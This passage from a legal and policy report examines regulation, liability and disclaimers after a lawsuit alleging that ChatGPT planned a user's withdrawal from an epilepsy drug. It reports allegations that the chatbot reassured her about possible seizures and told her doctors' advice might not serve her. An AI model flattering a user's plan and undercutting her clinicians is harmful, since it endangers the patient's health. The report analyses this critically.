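If OpenAI was better placed than Wan to find dangerous answers, a legislature or an agency could require it to look for them before a patient is harmed. People who favour such rules think lawsuits come too late and other companies learn too little from them. More than a year after suing, the Raines do not appear to have had a trial, and Megan Garcia settled before an appeals court could review the ruling in her case. Private settlements also tend to keep a company's test results and internal messages from the public.

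Many injuries never lead to a lawsuit. If Wan's parents had not found the conversations on her phone, they might have thought she had simply stopped taking her pills.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work well when a company knows more about a risk than a regulator does, because the threat of damages makes the company use what it knows. Rules work better when the company could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued for it. Lawsuits are often cheaper to administer, since courts deal only with cases where someone claims an injury. Shavell concluded that a sensible system would often use both.

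His test gives a mixed result for chatbots. OpenAI knows far more than any agency about how its models behave in long conversations, and it can probably afford to compensate individual families. Both facts favour lawsuits. But few people harmed by a chatbot's advice will trace the injury to it, and a small developer might go bankrupt after one large verdict. These are good reasons for rules on testing and reporting, which could reveal a problem before anyone dies, but weaker reasons for letting officials decide what a chatbot may tell users about epilepsy drugs.

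### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews some medical software before companies can sell it. In 1976, Congress gave the agency broad power to review medical devices before sale, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had injured many women. Most low-risk devices need no such review. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, and makers of high-risk devices have to prove safety and effectiveness directly.

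Under the legal definition in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's intention matters more than how customers use the product. An app sold for managing epilepsy medicines is therefore a device. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant and says that nobody should use it as a substitute for diagnosis or treatment, so it usually falls outside the definition even when a patient uses it that way. Similarly, according to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a general AI tool does not become a medical device in the EU just because it can answer medical questions.

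According to MedTech Dive, by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Millions of people can ask a chatbot about their medicines, even though no chatbot has passed the review that a much narrower medical program would need. *Managing vulnerability*, a paper on how young adults with chronic conditions use AI, calls this a loophole because developers can market a tool for "wellness" and avoid responsibility when users rely on it for medical purposes.

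The FDA need not rely only on OpenAI's description of ChatGPT, because it can also consider a product's advertising and design as evidence of what its maker intends. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Petrie-Flom Center, makes this argument about ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions that OpenAI announced in January 2026. Martin argues that its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms, so the FDA should treat it as an unregulated device. The argument is fairly strong for a product built around health but weaker for the general-purpose ChatGPT conversations described in reports of Wan's case. Even there, the FDA could cite OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT as a way to understand health information.

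### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026, ten days before Wan's parents say the taper began, the FDA issued two guidance documents that relaxed its approach to health software. Guidance explains how the agency intends to apply the law, but it does not bind companies or courts.

The first document concerns wellness products. Since 2016, federal law has excluded software from the device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. The FDA also generally chooses not to enforce those rules for low-risk programs that link healthy habits to a chronic disease, for example by promoting exercise to reduce the risk of high blood pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The document's 2026 version extended this policy to some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, but the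 policy still doesn't cover products that guide treatment or are intended to help people decide on a dose.

The second, reissued on 29 January, covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program is exempt from the device rules only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the reasons for them. The previous version treated a program as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer rather than a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA will generally not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

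Neither change exempted ChatGPT from a rule that had previously applied to it. A schedule for withdrawing an epilepsy drug is not wellness advice, and Wan was not a health professional. Under the decision-support guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. That would support the case for FDA action against a chatbot, but the agency would still have to show that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to make such recommendations.

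The FDA's leaders had little wish to set such rules. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables Decision Support Tools* quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, on tools that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google: "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency should promote these products while guarding against major safety concerns. Grouping ChatGPT with Google leaves out how closely ChatGPT fitted its answers to Wan, but Makary was realistic about the scale of the task, since an agency cannot review every answer that hundreds of millions of users receive.

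In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), two lawyers who advise device companies criticised how the FDA made the changes. They noted that the agency had not asked for public comment, which was unusual for revisions of this size, and questioned whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also pointed out that when the FDA merely declines to enforce a rule, it can start enforcing it later. They were writing about wearables and software for doctors, so their criticism applies to chatbots only indirectly.

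The people who would make that decision have also been changing. Makary resigned in May 2026, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December. Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

Under Diamantas, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper ranks risk on two scales. One runs from software that only informs people to software that acts by itself, and the other measures what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. Telling a person with epilepsy to stay off a necessary medicine would rank very high on the second scale. It would also rank above mere information on the first, because it directs the patient's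 treatment.

The ranking would help only if ChatGPT counted as a device, and Covington says the paper does not specify which functions count as devices. The FDA's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

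The FDA received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. Doctor and hospital groups want developers to be responsible for the safety of generative AI medical devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants closer oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. His proposal would address the gap that left ChatGPT unreviewed, but Congress would probably have to change the law first, because the current definition of a device depends on what the maker intends.

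### Rules in the states and in Congress

State legislatures have acted faster than the FDA, mostly in response to suicides and to chatbots that offer therapy. Few of their rules would have applied to a conversation about an epilepsy drug.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Who enforces it | Would it cover the conduct alleged in Wan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself | State licensing department | No, it concerns mental health care |
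| Nevada AB 406 | In force since July 2025 | Companies may not claim that AI can provide professional mental health care | State health officials | No, for the same reason |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A plan for responding to suicidal users, and regular reminders that the companion is not human | State attorney general | No, she was not asking about suicide |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A plan for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and notice that the chatbot is AI if users might be misled | Injured users, through lawsuits | Probably not |
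| Washington HB 2225 | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties for companion chatbots | Attorney general and users | No, and it came too late |
| New York S7263 | Bill, apparently not law | A chatbot may not give advice that only a licensed person may give | Injured users, through lawsuits | Yes, if it had applied in Washington |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in the US Senate | AI developers are liable for defective products | US and state attorneys general, and injured people | Yes, in principle |
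| CLAIM Act | Proposal in the US House | Makes it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Injured third parties | Doubtful, because she was a user |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm to third parties | A new federal regulator, and the courts | Doubtful, for the same reason |

The therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada regulate a profession. Illinois can fine an offender up to $10,000 for each violation, and Nevada up to $15,000. Wan discussed her loneliness and fears with ChatGPT, so a therapy law might have covered a few of her conversations, but not the ones about the taper.

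The companion chatbot laws come closer to covering Wan's case because she regarded ChatGPT as a friend. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which fits her use of ChatGPT fairly well. But the resulting duties concern suicide and self-harm, and Wan wanted to speak fluently in a job interview. A system that looked only for suicidal messages would not have flagged a message about gaps in awareness. Wan, a machine-learning engineer, would not have learned anything from a reminder that she was talking to a machine.

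California's AB 489 restricts how a chatbot presents itself, while New York's S7263 would regulate the advice it gives. The New York bill would make a company liable if its chatbot gave a substantive response, in medicine or several other professions, that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. An injured user could sue, and the company could not avoid liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. The bill would seem to cover planning a patient's withdrawal from a prescribed drug.

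The bill's main problem is that the same wording can also cover correct answers, since giving one can be as much the practice of medicine as giving a wrong one. A company might therefore block both, as it might under a strict reading of California's licensing law. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and under New York's rules it will lapse at the end of the year, when the legislative session ends.

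Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue AI developers over defective designs or missing warnings. It would also define AI systems as products in federal law, which would counter OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. As introduced, the bill generally requires a plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California law is more favourable to families on this point, because *Barker* requires the manufacturer to prove that its design's benefits outweighed the risks. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so Wan's parents could still use the California rule.

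The AI LEAD Act has not passed either chamber, as far as the public record shows. Every bill from this Congress lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

Two newer proposals appear to protect third parties more than users. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties bring claims against AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the policy publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

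This type of liability suits a case in which an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer. Wan was the user, and ChatGPT did nothing to anyone outside the conversation. Her parents were not users, but a wrongful death claim has to rest on a wrong done to her, so they would have trouble qualifying as the third parties these proposals are meant to cover. Transformer also reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

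### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. California's courts have left open whether such software is a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and injured people will sue in national courts under those laws. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after that date. They cannot help Wan's parents, because their daughter used an older model and died in Seattle.

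The directive is still a liability law, so it applies only after someone is harmed. It is relevant to the argument for advance rules because a developer can know beforehand that it will be liable for a defective program, and can test its model accordingly. The developer cannot use its terms of use to exclude this liability.

An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The rules on evidence make this easier in three steps.

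1. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
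3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant has shown them to be likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. In a European case with facts like Wan's, the family could present the chat history and ask for OpenAI's tests of long medical conversations. If OpenAI withheld them, it would have to prove that the model was safe. American plaintiffs can already demand extensive evidence before trial, so this would make more difference in European countries where courts order much less disclosure. The presumptions go further than anything Wan's parents can rely on in California, except the burden of proof that *Barker* puts on the manufacturer.

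The directive also gives companies some protection. A court cannot find a product defective only because a better one came out later, so OpenAI's newer models would not be enough to show that GPT-4o was defective. In most member states, a company can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. OpenAI would struggle to use that defence for sycophancy, which it publicly acknowledged in April 2025.

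European claimants will still face a version of the problem in *Winter*. *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021) concerned a home remedy in an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the physical newspaper.

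That was under the old directive, but the preamble to the new one repeats that information is not a product. A chatbot's maker will presumably argue that a wrong answer is information. The claimant can reply that the software's function is to generate answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The claimant's argument seems stronger for a program that writes a new reply to each patient, but courts will have to decide.

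The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. These gaps would matter most to a family like Wan's if a court decided that the advice was information, because the family would then have to prove negligence under ordinary national law.

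### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Another approach is to license the AI for a specific medical task. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which Doctronic, an AI health company, renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. A state office can suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. Doctronic may renew only medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, and the trial excludes controlled substances such as opioids. When the trial began, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the system could renew that group without review.

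Tanner reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance, which adds a private check on the system. An insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to examine the product, raise the premium if it performs badly and refuse cover if it is too dangerous. A patient injured by a bad prescription renewal would have an identifiable company to sue and an insurer able to pay.

Stinson (2026) explains in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* that the FDA has not tried to stop the trial largely because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. The FDA regulates medical products, while U.S. states license the people who treat patients. A chatbot that advises patients can escape both kinds of oversight if the FDA does not consider it a device and the state does not consider it a practitioner. Utah has addressed this gap for one product by supervising it somewhat as it would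 a new clinician.

Doctronic renews prescriptions for medicines that a clinician chose, whereas ChatGPT allegedly wrote a plan to stop one against the clinician's judgement and without his knowledge. A system with Doctronic's permission would not have been allowed to write that plan. But OpenAI never asked Utah or any other state for permission, and licensing careful companies does little about a general chatbot that gives the same advice without a licence. The state would also have to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against AI companies, which again raises the difficulty of separating advice from information.

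The trial will be more useful as evidence if Utah publishes the system's mistakes, especially renewals that a doctor would have refused. Even good results would not show that the system could safely handle a frightened patient who wanted to stop her medicine, which is much harder than handling a renewal request.

### The case against rules in advance

Opponents argue that rules can take away help that patients were using safely. Stinson credits the FDA's restraint with expanding tools that affect the cost of care, access to care and people's control over their own health. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because it represents businesses that would have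 to follow the rules. It does accept some regulation, and supports the FDA's idea of judging a device by how independently it operates and the consequences of a mistake.

There is some evidence from Illinois that regulation can reduce access. After the state's therapy law took effect, the company behind Ash, an app designed for mental health support, blocked users there, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. People in Illinois could still discuss the same problems with ChatGPT. A rule that depends on what a company says its product is for can push users from a specialised service to a general one that may have had less clinical testing. This is as much a criticism of this kind of rule as of regulation in general.

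Conflicting state rules are another difficulty, because a company that operates nationally has to either track where each user is and adjust its chatbot to fifty sets of definitions, or apply the strictest rule everywhere. If New York passed S7263, a patient in rural Montana might lose answers that Montana's legislature never objected to. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to manage this than small ones can.

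Federal politicians have tried to prevent such a patchwork. A budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a court or Congress would have to do that. Transformer reports that none of the three main proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI would override stronger state laws.

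A single national standard would be easier to follow than fifty state laws, and it could protect patients just as well if its requirements were comparable. But patients could lose protection if Congress overrode the state rules without replacing them. Families would then depend even more on lawsuits, if the new law still allowed them.

The speed at which models change is probably the hardest problem for supporters of rules set in advance. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later. A legislature that started working on the model's faults in 2024 could easily have finished after the model was removed. Rules that name particular features will usually be out of date, and a company can meet them while its newest model fails in some other way.

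Rules about results would last longer. A regulator could require companies to test every new model on long conversations in which a patient reports danger signs and keeps asking for reassurance, and to report serious injuries after release. This would have addressed the alleged failure in Wan's case without specifying how the model should work. The FDA is considering something similar for devices. MedTech Dive describes a proposed "competency-based assessment" modelled on doctors' exams and supervision, and the agency has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. But the more general the required result, the more room companies and courts have to argue over what counts as good enough. Critics make the same complaint about negligence law.

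Advance approval could also block families' lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during a heart procedure. The US Supreme Court held that he could not bring state-law claims over its design, because the FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review and federal law bars states from adding different requirements. The court had allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) over a pacemaker whose maker had used a quicker route to market, showing that it resembled an existing device.

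If the FDA approved a medical chatbot through its more demanding review process, a family like Wan's might no longer be able to sue over the chatbot's design, as they can now. Thorough review might make such deaths rarer, but if Congress also wanted injured patients to be able to sue, it would have to say so explicitly.

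## Whether disclaimers and terms of use shift responsibility

No agency reviewed ChatGPT before Wan asked it about lamotrigine, but OpenAI told users not to treat it as a professional. If she accepted that condition, the company can argue that she also accepted the risk of a wrong answer. The strength of that argument depends on where the disclaimer appeared, which could be in a contract that few people open, in a fixed line on the screen, or in an answer to a patient who has just described a symptom.

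### What OpenAI told its users

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, about two weeks before Wan's parents say the taper began. Under these terms, users agreed not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice" and to use it at their "sole risk". OpenAI also limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, which would be $240 for someone paying $20 a month. These limits apply only as far as the law allows. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same text in October 2026.

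Another clause forbids using output "relating to a person" to make medical or other important decisions "about them". OpenAI could argue that Wan broke this rule, but the wording fits an insurer deciding about a customer better than a patient deciding about herself. California courts also tend to read unclear contract wording against the company that wrote it.

OpenAI's separate *Usage policies* (2025), effective from 29 October 2025, come closer to her case. They barred people from using OpenAI's services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A personal schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug, written without her doctors' knowledge, seems to be exactly what this rule barred.

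Some users took the rule to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI replied that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand health information, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 quotes OpenAI's Karan Singhal as writing, "Model behavior remains unchanged." So OpenAI had reworded its rule for users without changing how ChatGPT would respond when they broke it.

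The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, saw the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, defends the general idea in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, saying that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their lawyer or doctor. That is reasonable, but Wan probably understood it. If the allegations are true, her mistake was to believe the chatbot's particular statements about her symptoms.

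The 2025 policy could even hurt OpenAI in court. In California, a user's misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to foresee. OpenAI's ban on tailored medical advice shows that it foresaw users asking for such advice.

The wording has since changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without involving a professional. A patient who asks about her own medicine no longer appears to break the rule. OpenAI dated the update 21 October, six days before Wan's parents sued, so their lawsuit cannot have prompted it. The company's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not mention the change to this clause.

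OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that the company does not intend its services for "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". This may help OpenAI more with the FDA, which considers a maker's intention, than with a jury. The *Healthcare Addendum*, part of OpenAI's contract with healthcare organisations, contains a fuller disclaimer. It states that the services cannot replace physicians, among others, and denies responsibility for any "course of treatment". These organisations usually have clinicians who can check an answer, while a patient at home may have nobody to do so.

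ChatGPT also shows users a short notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Users are more likely to see this notice than the terms of use, but it is the same whether they ask about a recipe or a possible seizure.

### Whether Wan could sign away the right to sue

A University of California hospital admitted Hugo Tunkl only after he signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them carefully. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce the form because a patient who needs treatment is not really free to reject such a condition.

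The court listed six features of agreements that are invalid for this reason. An agreement need not have all of them.

| Feature in *Tunkl* | How it applies to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | California already regulates some chatbots and how AI companies imply medical credentials |
| The service is very important to the public and often a necessity | Health advice can be, but many people use ChatGPT for convenience, and Wan had doctors |
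| The company serves any member of the public who meets its standards | OpenAI accepts almost anyone aged 13 or over |
| The company has much more bargaining power | Users cannot negotiate, though they can choose another chatbot |
| The contract is standard and offers no option to pay more for protection against negligence | OpenAI's consumer terms contain no such option |
| The customer is under the company's control and exposed to its carelessness | Wan depended on ChatGPT's answers but controlled what she took |

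The comparison with *Tunkl* is close on regulation, public access and the standard contract, and weakest on control. OpenAI could instead compare ChatGPT to a gym or a bicycle race, where California courts usually enforce releases because nobody has to take part. That argument is good for homework help but less convincing for medical advice, because *Tunkl* involved a medical service. The parents would still have to persuade the judge that ChatGPT was providing something similar.

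OpenAI's terms may also be too vague to release the company from liability for negligence. California courts expect such a release to be clear and explicit, and the terms never mention negligence. "Sole risk" could mean that OpenAI is not responsible even for its own carelessness, or only that users must accept some unavoidable errors.

Some claims would survive even a valid release. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents a company from contracting out of responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied it to a contract that limited damages for wilful wrongs without ruling them out entirely, so OpenAI's cap could also fail if the parents proved wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old with disabilities drowned at a city camp after her mother had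 signed a release. The court held that such a release could not cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care.

A contract is also a poor defence to strict product liability. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), a car dealer's limited warranty did not protect it from a claim for a driver's injuries after the brakes failed. OpenAI's terms therefore mainly threaten the claim for ordinary negligence. But that claim may be one of the few the parents have left if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service and the product claims fail.

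Relatives who sue for wrongful death never agreed to the terms of use themselves, but this helps them only in part, because a valid release by the person who died can still defeat their claim. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California appeals court held that a 19-year-old's release barred a suit over his drowning during a scuba course.

The parents are in a better position on arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. Under OpenAI's terms, users must arbitrate most disputes unless they opt out within 30 days, and they also give up the right to a jury trial. California appeals courts have usually refused to force relatives into arbitration when only the person who died had agreed to it. *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010) made an exception for malpractice claims against healthcare providers. OpenAI would find it awkward to rely on that exception while saying that ChatGPT does not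 provide medical care.

OpenAI must also show that Wan agreed to its terms. In *Sellers v. JustAnswer* (2021), a California appeals court held that customers who paid a website for an expert's answer were not bound by terms linked in small print near the payment button. A judge would therefore want to see the screens Wan saw when signing up and any later notices of changes to the terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, so a warning placed in the terms would reach few users, even though the terms may bind them all.

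### What makes a warning adequate

A clause that binds Wan as a contract could still fail as a warning. In their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents pleaded failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. The strict-liability claim depends on whether the maker knew of a risk, or could have known from the science of the time, and whether ordinary users would have recognised it without a warning. The negligence claim depends on whether a reasonably careful company would have warned users.

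Juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate. They can consider whether it was likely to reach the user, made the danger and its seriousness clear, and explained how to avoid harm. A buyer learns very little from the label "may be unsafe" on a ladder whose top step cannot hold an adult.

By the same standard, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes was probably too general. Wan needed to know that the program might approve her plan because it was hers, become less cautious as the conversation went on, and explain away a possible seizure. OpenAI had acknowledged in April 2025 that ChatGPT could be too agreeable, and that August that long conversations needed stronger safeguards. An ordinary user could easily know that chatbots invent facts without knowing about either problem.

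OpenAI might argue that Wan, as a machine-learning engineer, was no ordinary user. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said he had been injured by a gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court held that manufacturers need not warn trained users about dangers that people in their trade should already know. But Wan would have needed to recognise a medical danger as well as a technical one. Although people with epilepsy learn to recognise seizures, ChatGPT allegedly told her that hers were something else.

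Contradictory messages can also cancel an otherwise adequate warning. *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973) concerned a woman who died of a blood disorder after taking the antibiotic Chloromycetin. The manufacturer had warned doctors of the danger but had also promoted the drug heavily. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the promotion had canceled the effect of the warnings.

According to CPTV's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the state makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's marketing, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable without warning users that it could be dangerous. In Wan's case, ChatGPT itself contradicted the instruction in OpenAI's contract to consult professionals by telling her that doctors' advice might not serve her best. That reply was more recent and specific than the contract, and it was about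 her own situation.

A chatbot's tone can also weaken a disclaimer. Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT used emojis while discussing drugs with him and offered to make playlists to suit his mood, Bloomberg Law reports. A user who receives that kind of answer has little reason to think that the small disclaimer elsewhere on the screen applies to it.

OpenAI can fairly object that *Stevens* concerned sales staff and advertisements, which a company controls more directly than a model's replies. But OpenAI trained the model, chose to offer it, and had the technical means to attach a warning to a particular answer, whereas a drug company cannot add a warning to a bottle that has left the factory.

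Wan's use of Chinese also raises the question of whether a warning in English is enough. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin with an English warning label, and he became severely ill. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to print the warning in Spanish, partly because federal regulators required it only in English. Wan could read English, so an English notice was of some use to her. But a program that can discuss symptoms in Chinese can also give warnings in Chinese, and OpenAI would not have the printing and labelling problems that concerned the court in *Ramirez*.

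### Rulings from Canada and Germany

Outside the United States, companies have already tried to avoid responsibility for what their AI told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow customers to apply after their trip.

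The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the company was responsible for everything on its site and that customers should not have to check one part against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages.

The reasoning helps Wan's parents against any suggestion that ChatGPT, and not OpenAI, gave the advice. It helps them less on disclaimers, because OpenAI had told users to check ChatGPT's answers with a doctor. Nor does any company know in advance the right answer to every patient's question, the way it knows its own refund policy.

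Google, too, pointed out that its system can make mistakes, in a case about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it shows with search results. A Munich court ruled in the case in June 2026.

Neither decision settles a California injury case. The Canadian tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind even other Canadian courts. It awarded the price difference on a plane ticket. The Munich court applied German law to a search feature. A judge in San Francisco may find the reasoning in either decision useful, but would still have to apply California's rules on warnings, releases and causation to weeks of private conversation.

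### How often chatbots attach a disclaimer

A disclaimer inside the answer avoids some of the weaknesses of a contract or a fixed notice, but by 2025 models rarely gave one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025. The test used 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. It also used 1,500 medical images, made up of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. Each model received every question or image three times between February and April 2025.

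The researchers counted an answer only if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These are their averages for the written questions, by the models' release year.

| Year of release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Answers to medication questions had the lowest rate of disclaimers, at 2.5 per cent across all the models. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached disclaimers to 80.7 per cent of its mental health answers but only 0.3 per cent of its medication answers. Disclaimers about medication were therefore already rare before the models improved.

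Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached disclaimers to 68.8 per cent of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of its answers about other images. Even with the other three models at or near zero, a simple average would be about 10 per cent. The decline is clearer in OpenAI's models. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o attached disclaimers to 11.7 per cent of its answers about mammograms, and the November version attached none.

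More accurate models also tended to give fewer disclaimers with images. A developer might argue that a better model needs fewer of them. But patients can't tell which answers are wrong, and they may find it harder to doubt a mistake from a model that is usually right.

The study is limited evidence about Wan's case. The researchers sent single questions through the developer interface, so they did not test long conversations or count the notice on ChatGPT's screen. The newest models they tested are also well over a year old. More importantly, they did not count advice to consult a doctor. ChatGPT gave Wan that advice early on, and it was probably more useful to her than being told she was talking to an AI, which she already knew.

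### Whether disclaimers change what people do

Experiments suggest that a general notice has little effect and that expressing doubt within the answer has a larger one. Metzger and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, showed 594 people a mock-up of a chatbot. Warning them beforehand that it might give false information did not change how much they trusted it. An authoritative style increased their trust, and those who trusted it more were more easily persuaded.

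Kim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the answer itself expresses uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some of its mistakes. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

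Both experiments were short, and the participants had much less reason than Wan to want a particular answer. She had used ChatGPT for years and needed to find work within weeks. A single expression of doubt might have affected her less than it affected the volunteers, especially if reassurance followed. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a standing notice kept users cautious enough.

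A warning would have been more likely to work if it had named the danger. When Wan described a gap in her awareness, ChatGPT could have told her that it might be a seizure, that reducing her medicine might have caused it, and that she should contact her epilepsy clinic urgently, or get emergency help if she could not do so safely. That would have given her something to do and directed her to people who knew her history.

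The timing of a warning matters as much as its wording. A chatbot that tells a patient to see a doctor only at the start of a long conversation has not warned her about a symptom that develops later. The chatbot has to warn her when she reports the symptom, in the language she is using, and again if she asks for reassurance.

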